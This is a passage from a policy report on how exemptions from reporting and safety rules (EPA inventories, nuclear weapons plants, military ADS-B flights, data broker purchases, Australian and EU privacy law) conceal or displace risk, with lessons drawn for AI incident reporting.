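The EPA changed its reporting limits to reduce paperwork. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group that opposed the change, calculated in *Stolen Inventory* that it would keep nearly 600,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year out of the public record in California alone. Congress restored the old limits in a spending law in March 2009.

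The main effect of the 2006 rule was to conceal information. A site that qualified for the short form could immediately leave out its quantities, without handing its chemicals to another company or changing how it worked. Because the rule was loosened and then tightened again, researchers could in principle test whether sites also became more careless in between, but the loosened rule removed the figures they would need.

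The short form left out less information than a full exemption would have. Neighbours could still learn that a chemical was on the site and ask about it. An AI regulator that received only a two-line notice from a small developer would likewise know that something had happened and whom to call.

### What changes when pollution has a price

A carbon price gives companies a much stronger reason to move production than a reporting duty does. Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and companies must hold a permit for every tonne they emit. A plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year and has to buy all its permits at $15 each would pay $7.5 million a year. Moving a tenth of its production somewhere without a carbon price would save it $750,000 a year.

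Reporting costs far less. When EPA (2025) proposed ending the greenhouse gas program, it estimated that businesses would save up to $2.4 billion in total rather than per year, or about $300,000 for each of the 8,000 sites. The agency was arguing for repeal, so it had no reason to choose a low figure. Moving a tenth of a large plant's production would save almost none of this, because the plant would still have to file its report.

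After California introduced cap-and-trade for large industrial sites in 2013, companies short of money shifted production and emissions to plants they already owned in other states, according to records for 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies. Companies that could raise money easily did not. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite predicted that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could push production and its emissions to places outside the treaty's limits.

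This evidence of displacement is stronger than the evidence from the reporting program, because it covers production and total emissions as well as emission rates. It also fits the difference in incentives. But the two sets of figures measure different things, so they can't show exactly how much more displacement a carbon price causes than the reporting program does.

A price on pollution doesn't always push it elsewhere. When American power companies with plants in several states came under cap-and-trade in one of them, they reduced their holdings of fossil-fuel plants in states without it and bought more renewable ones, perhaps because they expected other states to adopt similar rules. But selling a coal plant doesn't necessarily reduce emissions, because the new owner may run it just as hard.

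AI incident reporting falls somewhere between these two cases. The paperwork costs little, but any lawsuits or inspections that followed would add to the cost with each incident, as a carbon price does with each tonne. A developer that expected many incidents might then behave more like the companies in California, particularly if it was short of money and already had an exempt subsidiary or contractor that could take the work.

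The California case also shows why reporting rules should cover as many parties as possible. The plant records came from the EPA's mandatory reporting, which applied in every state, including those without a carbon price. Without reports from those states, researchers would have seen emissions fall in California and might have called the policy a success.

### The program's uncertain future

In September 2025, the EPA proposed permanently removing that reporting duty for 46 of the program's 47 categories of emitters. The remaining category is the petroleum sector, whose reporting Congress required in 2022 but has since put on hold until 2034, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*.

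As of December 2026, the EPA has not finalized the proposal, so the duty remains in force, but the agency has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and EPA's *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027* (2026) announced a further extension to 10 March 2027.

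Many companies that have to report to the EPA's greenhouse gas reporting program want to keep it, at least in part. They told the EPA that it helps them comply with foreign laws and show customers that their products have low emissions, according to *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, an overview by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. For these companies, the benefits of reporting seem to exceed the cost. If so, they have no reason to move their work to an exempt site.

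Their support has limits, though. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) used public records to show that oil and gas companies had asked the EPA to preserve the program while pressing it to weaken a new method for calculating methane emissions. One industry consultant predicted that the method would make some companies' reported emissions four to ten times higher, while another expected a rise of only about 16%. Either increase would come from the new calculation, not from more gas being released. Companies that accept a duty to report may still fight hard over what they have to count, and AI developers could do the same over the definition of a critical safety incident.

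States could fill part of the gap. New York adopted its own mandatory reporting rule in December 2025, partly in case the federal one disappeared, and expects the first reports in June 2027. But Beveridge & Diamond warn that some state rules depend on the federal program. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities, for example, refer to federal measurement methods without saying which version, so they could become obsolete if the EPA repeals those methods. California avoided this problem by copying the federal rules as they stood on particular dates. State AI laws that accept federal reports in place of state ones face a similar risk if a future federal program ends.

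Repeal would at least let researchers better test what reporting does, because power plants would still send emissions data to the Department of Energy. If publicity caused the 7% fall, emission rates at large plants should drift back up. And if owners had been letting their exempt plants get dirtier to protect their published figures, they would no longer have a reason to.

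## What happens when the military and government are exempt from safety rules?

The Toxics Release Inventory at first did not cover the federal government, one of the country's largest polluters. Congress wrote the 1986 law for private companies, so federal agencies did not have to report releases from their own bases and factories. Those factories included nuclear weapons plants, which had operated for about four decades with very little outside inspection.

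### The weapons plants that regulated themselves

After the Second World War, Congress put one civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both making nuclear weapons and keeping the work safe. The Department of Energy inherited both jobs in 1977. Companies such as Rockwell ran the plants under contract, but the agency in charge set most of the rules, checked whether the companies followed them, and decided what the public could know.

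In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main US law on hazardous waste. The department argued that the law did not apply to its weapons plants because the Atomic Energy Act already governed them. An environmental group sued over the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in 1984 a federal court rejected the department's argument. Over the same decade, the public learned what had been happening at several sites:

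- At Oak Ridge, the department disclosed in 1983 that it had lost or could not account for roughly 2 million pounds of mercury. Most of the losses dated from the 1950s and early 1960s, and some of the mercury had run into a creek that flows through the city.
- At Hanford, in Washington State, the department released 19,000 pages of documents in 1986. They described large releases of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, including a deliberate one in 1949. Hanford also stores waste in 177 underground tanks, and the department assumes that about a third of them have leaked, losing around a million gallons in total.
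- At Rocky Flats, in Colorado, the FBI raided the plant in 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

Some of the secrecy had a real purpose. Y-12 used its mercury to purify lithium for hydrogen bombs, so anyone who knew how much mercury it used could have estimated how much lithium the United States was making. But keeping the figure from the Soviet Union did not require keeping it from every inspector outside the agency. A state official with a security clearance could have learned of the losses without publishing them.

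The department's first full estimate, in 1995, put the cost of cleaning up the weapons complex at about $230 billion over 75 years. By 2019, its accounts showed environmental liabilities of about $505 billion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

These sums don't measure the harm the exemption caused. Any large weapons program would have produced radioactive waste that needed storage, and private chemical companies also dumped waste carelessly in the 1950s, when no federal law on hazardous waste existed. The exemption probably did most of its damage by delaying discovery. Mercury and solvents are much cheaper to deal with before they spread into soil and groundwater, and for decades nobody outside the agency could insist that it look for them.

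### Fines in 1992, reports in 1993

The 1984 ruling gave the plants a legal duty but left the penalties uncertain. Ohio tried to fine the Energy Department over its uranium plant at Fernald, but in April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations. The department then had a legal duty but faced no such fines, like smaller frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act.

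Congress responded in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law as they would fine a private company. It also let the EPA issue orders to other agencies and required yearly inspections of federal sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The Energy Department had to list its "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and draw up plans to treat it. Because the country had little capacity to treat this waste, Congress gave the department three years before it could face fines for storing it.

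The Act changed only the hazardous waste law, so it did not settle whether states could fine agencies for polluting rivers. After it passed, the department still regulated most of the purely radioactive material at its own sites.

In August 1993, President Clinton separately issued Executive Order 12856, which required federal sites that handled enough of a listed chemical to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, starting with their figures for 1994. Agencies also had to aim to halve their toxic releases by the end of 1999. Every federal site had previously been exempt from reporting automatically. Under the order, an agency with a secret to protect needed the president to exempt the specific site.

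The inventory still had a large gap because it lists chemicals but not radioactivity, so a neighbour of a weapons plant could look up its solvents but not its plutonium. Because the reporting duty came from an executive order, a later president could also withdraw it without asking Congress.

The weapons plants are a case of concealment. There is no sign that the government moved polluting work into them to avoid reporting it, since nobody else was making hydrogen bombs. The agency also stretched its exemption beyond its purpose. Congress had given it control over nuclear materials and weapons secrets, and it used that authority to argue that it did not have to follow the usual rules on ordinary chemicals.

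### Permission to fly unseen

There is a better record of how people used a more recent exemption, for military aircraft. Since January 2020, aircraft in most of the busiest US airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, a device that broadcasts their position, altitude and speed about once a second. Air traffic controllers can pick up the signal, and so can other aircraft that carry a receiver, called ADS-B In.

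The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, adopted this requirement in 2010 with no exception for national security, although the Defense Department had already raised concerns about it. By 2019, hobbyists with cheap receivers were sending data to websites that mapped aircraft in real time, so a drug trafficker could watch a police surveillance plane approach. In July 2019, the FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) exempted "sensitive" government flights on which broadcasting could compromise the mission or endanger people.

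The purpose was reasonable, but the FAA gave itself little control over how agencies used the exemption. It said it would defer to each agency on which missions were sensitive and approve broad types of mission instead of individual flights. Its examples included counter-terrorism and border surveillance, but also "VIP transport", which could cover a general's trip across town. Contractors flying in support of these missions could use the exemption too. The FAA put the rule into force at once, without first asking for public comment. It expected the rule to have no effect on safety and did not expect agencies to use the exemption routinely.

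At least two military units near Washington always used their exemption from the rule that aircraft broadcast their position by ADS-B. In a June 2023 letter, the Defense Department told Eleanor Holmes Norton, the city's delegate in Congress, that the Army's aviation brigade at Fort Belvoir and the Marine squadron that flies the president's helicopters flew "100 percent of their missions with the ADS-B off". Senator Maria Cantwell quoted the letter in March 2025, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The DOD helicopter involved in January's fatal DCA accident*. Her office had also received reports of military aircraft flying without ADS-B at funerals in Arlington Cemetery and at a recruiting event at Howard University.

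The 100% figure may not cover all flights, because it is unclear whether "missions" included training flights. Two other senators, Ted Cruz and Jerry Moran, asked the head of Army aviation, Brigadier General Matthew Braman, whether it did. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), they complained that a month after meeting him they still did not know how often the Army turned the signal off. GAO had counted about 11,000 military flights a year in the region between 2017 and 2019, but no public source showed how many of them broadcast their position, so ordinary pilots could not have looked it up before the fatal crash.

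At a hearing in July 2025, an Army witness said the Army's practice complied with its own policy and with an agreement between the Defense Department and the FAA, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). Rick Dressler, who manages flights for a medical helicopter operator in the area, told the same hearing that aircraft flying without the signal added "an unacceptable layer of complexity and risk".

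Both could be right. Once each agency could decide for itself, by broad category, what was sensitive, it could go from occasional to constant use of the exemption without acting in bad faith. Leaving the signal off was simpler for a unit than deciding flight by flight, and nobody outside was counting how often this happened. This is the clearest example of an exemption growing beyond its purpose. It is not displacement, because there is no evidence that any agency handed flights to the Army to keep them unseen.

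### The collision of 29 January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter from Fort Belvoir collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight and was not broadcasting ADS-B Out. The exemption applied because the Defense Department considered the helicopter's routes and landing sites sensitive.

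The NTSB investigated and concluded that the exemption had not caused the crash, although many people had suspected that it had. Homendy (2026) set out the agency's full analysis in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, including its finding that the missing signal "did not contribute to this accident". Radar was already tracking the helicopter, so the NTSB judged that ADS-B Out would not have warned the controller appreciably sooner. The jet's pilots could not have received the helicopter's signal either, because the jet had no ADS-B In.

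The helicopter's crew may have been trying to broadcast. About eight minutes before the crash, they switched their transponder to a mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out, which was against Army procedure during a flight. The signal still did not go out, and a law requiring the helicopter to broadcast would not by itself have fixed that.

The NTSB put most of the blame elsewhere. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter flying over the river's eastern bank at the recommended maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above that maximum. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners, which is difficult at night against city lights. One controller was handling both helicopters and planes, and the helicopter's crew didn't hear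 part of a crucial instruction because someone on board had pressed a microphone button.

A receiver in the jet would probably have mattered more than the exemption did. In the NTSB's simulation, an alert system using ADS-B In would have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and told them where to look. The actual warning came about 20 seconds before and consisted of the words "traffic, traffic". The NTSB criticised Army procedures that stopped crews from turning the signal on in flight, because such receivers work best when every aircraft broadcasts. That is a reason to narrow the exemption for future flights, but it does not make the exemption a cause of this crash.

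### Near misses that the Army did not know about

The crash is relevant to this report mainly because of the near misses that came before it. Helicopters and planes had been passing dangerously close to each other near the airport for years, and several systems had recorded this, as Homendy's testimony describes.

| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport | Use before the crash |
|---|---|---|
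| Voluntary reports by airline and other pilots, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes | Airlines and the FAA reviewed reports but did not identify the danger |
| FAA radar data, 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | The FAA did not use it to track close encounters |
| Automated FAA risk data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Few people had access, and nobody monitored it actively |
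| Army near-miss and hazard reports | No near midair collisions | The Army had nothing to review |

The last row is the most striking. Army pilots had systems for reporting hazards, but the brigade's safety manager said its pilots had filed no hazard reports, on any subject, in the year before the crash. The Army also did not take part in the program through which airlines and the FAA share safety data, and it had no program to check recorded flight data to find helicopters that had flown above the permitted height.

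A shortage of staff is a more plausible explanation for the lack of reports than fear, since the NTSB found that crews felt comfortable raising concerns with their superiors. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

Many Army pilots probably didn't know they had been in a near miss. When a helicopter without its own collision-warning system sets off an airliner's, only the airliner's crew hears the alarm. Someone then has to identify the helicopter and tell its operator, which the NTSB noted becomes harder with time, particularly if the helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out. The exemption may have made it harder to learn from near misses, even though it did not cause the collision. This is an inference, and the NTSB did not estimate how often it happened.

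There is some evidence that operators respond when they are told about safety problems. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners. An Army representative told investigators that the Army would have found the same information valuable.

But the FAA had most of this information and missed the danger too. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers proposed moving the helicopter route, but their proposal failed. Even if the Army had reported every close call, the FAA would still have had to act on the reports. An exemption can keep useful information from a regulator, but ending it won't help much if the regulator ignores the information it already has.

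### What Congress has changed

The Army said in April 2025 that it would leave the signal off on fewer flights, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Congress took much longer to agree on what to do.

Congress's first attempt may have made matters worse. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 required military aircraft to broadcast their position near Washington but allowed waivers for national security. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reported that the NTSB strongly opposed the Washington provisions, saying they would give military training flights "unfettered access" to the airspace. The law firm review *Sunset above the clouds* (DLA Piper, 2026) likewise describes the act as widening the military's exemption. More usefully, the bill directed the Pentagon to disclose past near misses between military and commercial aircraft, according to AVweb's *Defense Bill Requires Military Helicopter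 Alerts Near Busy Airspaces*.

The Senate passed a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, but the House failed to pass it in February 2026 and later passed a rival, the ALERT Act. In mid-November, negotiators agreed on ADS-B In but had not settled the military provisions, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). The two chambers' committees announced a final agreement on 7 December. It was not yet law that evening, when Scripps News reported in *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) that Congress was "ready to vote".

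Cantwell, one of the bill's main sponsors, described its terms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The announcement speaks at one point of eliminating the exemption, but the bill would narrow it:

- routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying most federal officials would no longer count as sensitive;
- the FAA would have to review the exceptions every year;
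- the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight, and agencies that use the exemption would face yearly compliance reviews;
- GAO would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change.

A pilot's annual evaluation is a proficiency flight, so the new rules would probably require a flight like the one that ended in the collision to broadcast. The bill also requires ADS-B In, which would address the danger the NTSB considered more important. The deadline for ADS-B In is 2031, according to Walsh's report *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026).

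The GAO comparison may be the hardest part to carry out because it requires figures for how often agencies used the old exemption. The Army's difficulty in answering Cruz and Moran suggests that nobody kept a full count. The FAA could have required a yearly total from 2019 onwards, which would have been much easier and need not have revealed where any aircraft went.

### How the military investigates its own accidents

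Exempt bodies can still take care over safety. The armed services normally conduct their own serious investigations of crashes that involve only military aircraft. The NTSB investigated the Washington collision because one of the aircraft was civilian.

The services sort accidents, which they call mishaps, by severity. Class A, the most severe category, includes any mishap that kills someone, destroys an aircraft or, under limits in force since late 2019, causes at least $2.5 million in damage. A serious crash usually leads to two separate investigations. One is used only to prevent further accidents. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services may not discipline those witnesses based on what they say. The other gathers evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action, and the public can usually obtain its report with some parts removed.

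This arrangement resembles the safe harbours that some researchers want for AI developers. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt can tell the safety investigators without ending their own career, and the service can then check the same bolt on every other aircraft of that type. The Supreme Court protected the arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) by letting the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements from equipment makers that an injured pilot was suing.

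The services publish accident counts and rates per 100,000 flight hours, so outsiders can see whether a type of aircraft is becoming more dangerous. In 2020, a commission created by Congress used their records to report that accidents between 2013 and 2018 had killed 198 people, destroyed 157 aircraft and cost more than $9 billion. No comparable figures exist for any government's AI accidents.

Outsiders cannot read the confidential witness statements or the safety investigators' full reasoning, so they can't judge whether a service found the real cause of a crash or fixed it. They also have little way of knowing how many near misses a service failed to record. The Army's files were empty, as they would be for a brigade that had never come close to an airliner, and it took a civilian investigation with access to radar data to show that near misses had occurred.

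Who bears the harm may explain why the military investigates crashes carefully while near-miss reports are missing. When a military aircraft crashes, the service loses its own people and an expensive machine, so it has a strong reason to find out why. A near miss with an airliner does the service no harm, and most of the people at risk are civilians. Pollution from the weapons plants also harmed people outside the agency, as well as many of the plants' own workers. If the same is true of military AI, a defence ministry can probably be trusted to investigate a failure that kills its own soldiers, but outsiders will need some other way to learn of one that nearly kills civilians.

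## What do exemptions in privacy law show?

American agencies usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But they can often buy similar records, without asking a judge, from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Unlike the nuclear weapons plants and the Army's helicopters, which were themselves exempt, agencies that do this rely on an exempt supplier.

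### How an agency can buy what it could not demand

Two laws protect Americans' phone and internet records from the government, and neither one clearly reaches brokers. Slides from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), a state regulator, call the result the "data broker loophole". It works in four steps:

1. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that getting a long record of a phone's location from a phone company counts as a search.
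2. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from giving customers' data to the government without a warrant or other legal order. But it covers only certain kinds of service provider, and its ban on sharing customer records (as opposed to the contents of messages) applies only to sharing with the government.
3. Data brokers generally aren't providers of those kinds, and neither are many apps. A weather app can collect its users' locations and sell them to a broker, which can sell them on.
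4. An agency buys the data. Anyone else could have bought it too, so the intelligence agencies' rules class it as "publicly available", like a newspaper.

In January 2022, a panel of outside advisers reported on these purchases to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies (ODNI Senior Advisory Group, 2022). The government declassified most of the report in June 2023. The panel complained that the rules had fallen behind the market. When the government wrote them, "publicly available" meant things like the phone book, and people could choose to have an unlisted number. Brokers now sell detailed records on nearly everyone, most of whom don't know it and can't easily avoid it. An agency could use such records to identify every person who attended a protest. The panel deliberately avoided legal questions and did not say that the purchases were illegal.

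The same kind of record therefore gets very different treatment depending on how an agency obtains it.

| | Demanding it from a phone company | Buying it from a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A judge | The agency's own officials |
| Reason required | Probable cause | An authorised mission that the data would serve |
| People covered | Usually one person or a few | Possibly millions |
| Record outside the agency | A court file | Perhaps a contract |

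The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data. The panel listed arguments that might support this view. One is that a person who shares data with a company may lose the right to object when the company passes it on. Another is that the seller may be able to consent to the sale without asking that person. EPIC, a privacy group, disagreed in a joint comment to the White House budget office, arguing that agencies use purchases to evade both the Fourth Amendment and privacy statutes.

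The director's office has been more cautious about data that agencies demand than about data they buy. It said in writing that agencies would seek persistent location data only under the parts of surveillance law that require probable cause, in case *Carpenter* applied to intelligence work. An agency might therefore ask a court for one suspect's movements while buying location data about other people.

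An agency that buys the data can still control how its staff use it. The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone locations from around the world and put the American ones in a separate database. To search it, staff needed approval from the agency's lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leaders, who gave permission only five times in two and a half years. No one outside the agency had to approve a search.

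### Does buying replace going to court?

The panel's report contains two signs that agencies buy data instead of collecting it in other ways. One is in the CIA's guidelines, which allow a method only if a less intrusive one would not be enough. They class collecting publicly available information among the least intrusive methods, and purchased data counts as publicly available. The panel concluded that such rules "essentially encouraged" agencies to buy. This can defeat the purpose of the rule, because buying a file on a million people may invade more privacy than wiretapping one person.

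The other sign is that the panel's classified briefings covered how purchases could reduce the cost and risk of gathering information clandestinely. This is displacement from the government to the market, since a private company collects what an agency would otherwise have collected. But the work it replaced was spying, and the public version of the report doesn't show how often a purchase replaced a warrant.

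The agencies did not know what they had bought. Officials tried to list the purchases in early 2021, but the results were incomplete and unreliable. A year later, the panel asked only for representative samples.

Some of the purchases let agencies do something they could not have done before, because no judge would approve a warrant for the movements of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. In these cases the loophole created a new activity rather than displacing or concealing an existing one.

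Agencies also have a much stronger reason to find a way around a warrant requirement than AI developers have to find a way around a reporting duty, because a judge can refuse a warrant and end that line of inquiry. Agencies' purchases of brokered data therefore show that work can move to an exempt supplier, but they are weak evidence of how much work would move to avoid a report. Still, an agency could easily copy this approach. If it had to report failures of its own AI systems, it could buy finished analysis from a contractor instead, and nobody would have to report the contractor's failures unless the law also covered the contractor.

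### Where reform stands in 2026

The panel recommended that the agencies keep a running catalogue of the data they buy, adopt common standards for buying it, and write more precise rules for sensitive data. The agencies accepted the recommendations and approved a shared framework in May 2024. In a statement, the director's office, ODNI (2024), acknowledged that records which seem harmless alone can threaten privacy once somebody combines and analyses them.

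The panel looked only at data that any member of the public could buy, but the framework's definition, given on the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* page, also includes data that companies voluntarily provide for the government's exclusive use.

In September 2026, the director's office published its first report on the purchases, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman (2026) writes in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that this widened the gap between the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement, which has not yet disclosed what it buys. Requiring one group of agencies to publish figures can at least draw attention to the others.

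The FBI buys data. At a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked its director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools", according to FedScoop (2026). Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, also quoted Patel as saying that the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and the 1986 Act and had produced "valuable intelligence". Patel may be right about the 1986 Act, since it does not cover brokers, which reformers want to change.

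Congress has come close to closing the loophole. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, and the Senate voted on the same reform but did not adopt it. The reform is now Title II of the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026. The bill would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. It would also extend Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, for four years.

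Closing the loophole means amending the 1986 Act, which is separate from the law that contains Section 702. But the two laws are closely linked and share technical definitions, as a coalition letter published by Demand Progress (2026) explains. The coalition opposed renewing Section 702 until Congress dealt with brokers. Because Section 702 has to be renewed periodically, a renewal bill is one of the few surveillance bills that Congress has a strong reason to pass.

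Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing court approvals last until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The policy group supports the reform bill partly because AI could combine intercepted messages with purchased location and search histories to build a detailed picture of a person's life. It also reports that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the main watchdog for Section 702, can no longer issue new critical reports.

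*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress takes office. If they renew it without the ban on purchases, the ban's supporters will lose their best chance of passing it soon.

### Australia's small business exemption

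American law does not cover brokers because of the kind of company they are, whereas Australia's Privacy Act does not cover most companies because of their size. A business with annual turnover of A$3 million or less is generally exempt, so it has no duty under the Act to keep personal data secure or to tell people when it loses their data, according to Biometric Update. Since 2018, larger businesses have had to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm.

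The exemption covers nearly every business in the country. In 2008, when the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) recommended ending the exemption, it cited an estimate of up to 94%. By 2023 the figure was 95%, or 2.3 million businesses, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The exemption must cover a much smaller share of Australians' personal data, because the privacy law still applies to banks, phone companies and large retailers.

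The Act covers some small businesses because of what they do. These include health care providers and businesses that trade in personal information, though the latter can stay exempt by getting the consent of the people concerned. The Act also covers small companies that belong to a larger group and contractors that handle data for the federal government. As a result, a bank can't avoid the Act by moving its customer files to a small subsidiary, and a federal agency can't avoid it by hiring a small firm.

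Australia exempted small businesses because they posed little risk to privacy and because complying would burden them unreasonably, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward. In February 2023, a review by the Attorney-General's Department proposed ending the exemption. REB's *Privacy Act to take in small businesses* reported the official reason, which was that people expect their information to be safe with small businesses too. The argument that small businesses pose little risk has also become weaker, because a ten-person company with an app can now hold records on a million people, which few small businesses could have done in 2000.

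The review took the burden on small firms seriously. According to the National Law Review, it proposed to end the exemption only after four things had happened:

- the government had analysed the impact;
- it had developed support for small businesses;
- it had worked out with them how to comply in proportion to the risk, for example through a code;
- small businesses were in a position to comply.

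It also proposed some quicker changes, including extending the law to small businesses that collect biometric data for facial recognition and ending the exemption for those that trade in personal information with people's consent. Both would cover small businesses whose work is especially risky, without waiting to cover 2.3 million others.

Business groups objected, including the Internet Association of Australia (2023), which wanted to keep the exemption and noted that the department had planned to do so in an earlier discussion paper. It also argued that the government should use any impact analysis to decide whether to end the exemption. The second point is fair, because an analysis that starts after the decision can only affect how the government carries it out.

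In September 2023 the government agreed "in principle" to end the exemption, after an impact analysis and a transition period. That is a weaker commitment than full agreement, which the government gave to 38 of the review's 116 proposals, according to Adams on the business site SmartCompany. The first package of privacy reforms, which Parliament passed in late 2024, left the exemption in place 16 years after the ALRC's recommendation. An exemption that covers most of a country's businesses can therefore be very hard to remove.

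The official case for ending the exemption isn't based on any measurement of displacement, and no well-known study seems to have tested whether companies stay below A$3 million, or pass data to exempt firms, to avoid the Act. A researcher could start by checking tax records for bunching just below A$3 million that appeared after breach notification began in 2018. It would be harder to find out whether the data had become less safe, because exempt businesses don't have to report their breaches.

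The exemption probably conceals risk more than it moves it. A hairdresser or small online shop was already below the threshold before the duty existed, so it benefited without moving anything. Large companies also gain less than they might expect by giving data to a small contractor, because under the Act a company still "holds" data that it controls, even if another firm stores it. The company may therefore still have to report a breach at the contractor. AI laws could similarly require a developer to report what goes wrong when a contractor tests its model.

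### The EU's line between companies and states

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union issued two judgments on private companies that handle personal data because a government has ordered them to for national security. In one case, the campaign group Privacy International had challenged British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data from phone and internet companies. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The other case, *La Quadrature du Net*, concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such data in case the authorities needed it.

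According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2020), Britain argued that EU law did not apply at all. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The e-Privacy Directive, the EU law on the confidentiality of communications, also excludes state activities in defence and state security.

The Court rejected this argument because companies were handling the data. The directive governs how communications companies handle personal data, and a company does that when it has to store its customers' records or send them to an intelligence agency, whatever the purpose. The exclusion for state security covers only what states do themselves, so it does not extend to what they require companies to do.

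The directive's exceptions supported this reading. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union notes that Article 15(1) lets governments pass laws that limit privacy rights to protect national security. If every national security measure were outside the directive, governments would not need that permission.

The Court also said that the directive does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing any duty on a company. The state is still bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

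Where EU law applied, governments could still make companies help them get data in an emergency, but they had to justify doing so. In *Privacy International*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out laws that make companies send everyone's data to the intelligence agencies. But in *La Quadrature du Net*, it allowed governments to make companies keep everyone's data for a limited time when a serious threat to national security is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order.

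Under the same reasoning, a company that supplies AI to a security agency could have to report faults in its product while the agency's own operations stayed exempt. But the 2020 rulings depend on the wording of the directive, so they don't establish this for AI. In 2006 the Court decided that EU data protection law did not cover private airlines' transfers of passenger records to American authorities, because the law then excluded data handling for public security, whoever did it. The AI Act's defence exclusion, which applies "regardless of the type of entity", is closer to that older wording.

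Laws that treat companies and states differently can also give states a reason to do more themselves. American law restricts what the government can demand but leaves brokers largely free to sell, so the government has turned to buying data. The European rulings restrict what governments can order companies to do but don't cover what governments do themselves. An intelligence agency could avoid those limits by tapping a cable itself instead of sending an order to a phone company. How often this has happened is unknown, and building the equipment would cost far more than sending an order.

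A duty on suppliers to report AI incidents would have another weakness. A phone company knows what data it has handed over, but a company that sells a model to a security agency may never learn what the model did on the agency's classified network.

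## Is risky AI work moving to defence and government?

In May 2026, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the US Defense Department's classified networks. As a result, more AI work is happening where incident reporting laws may not apply. Knowing how much a defence contract exempts would help show whether the companies agreed in order to avoid reporting.

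### What "exclusively" means in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as somebody sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies. It depends on how people use a system, so software that is exempt in military use can fall under the Act when police use it. *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, covers the main combinations of excluded and non-excluded uses.

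| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must make the system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a targeting system only for an army | No | Nobody |
| The army lends that system to the police, even temporarily | Yes, to the police use | The police, unless the system already complies |
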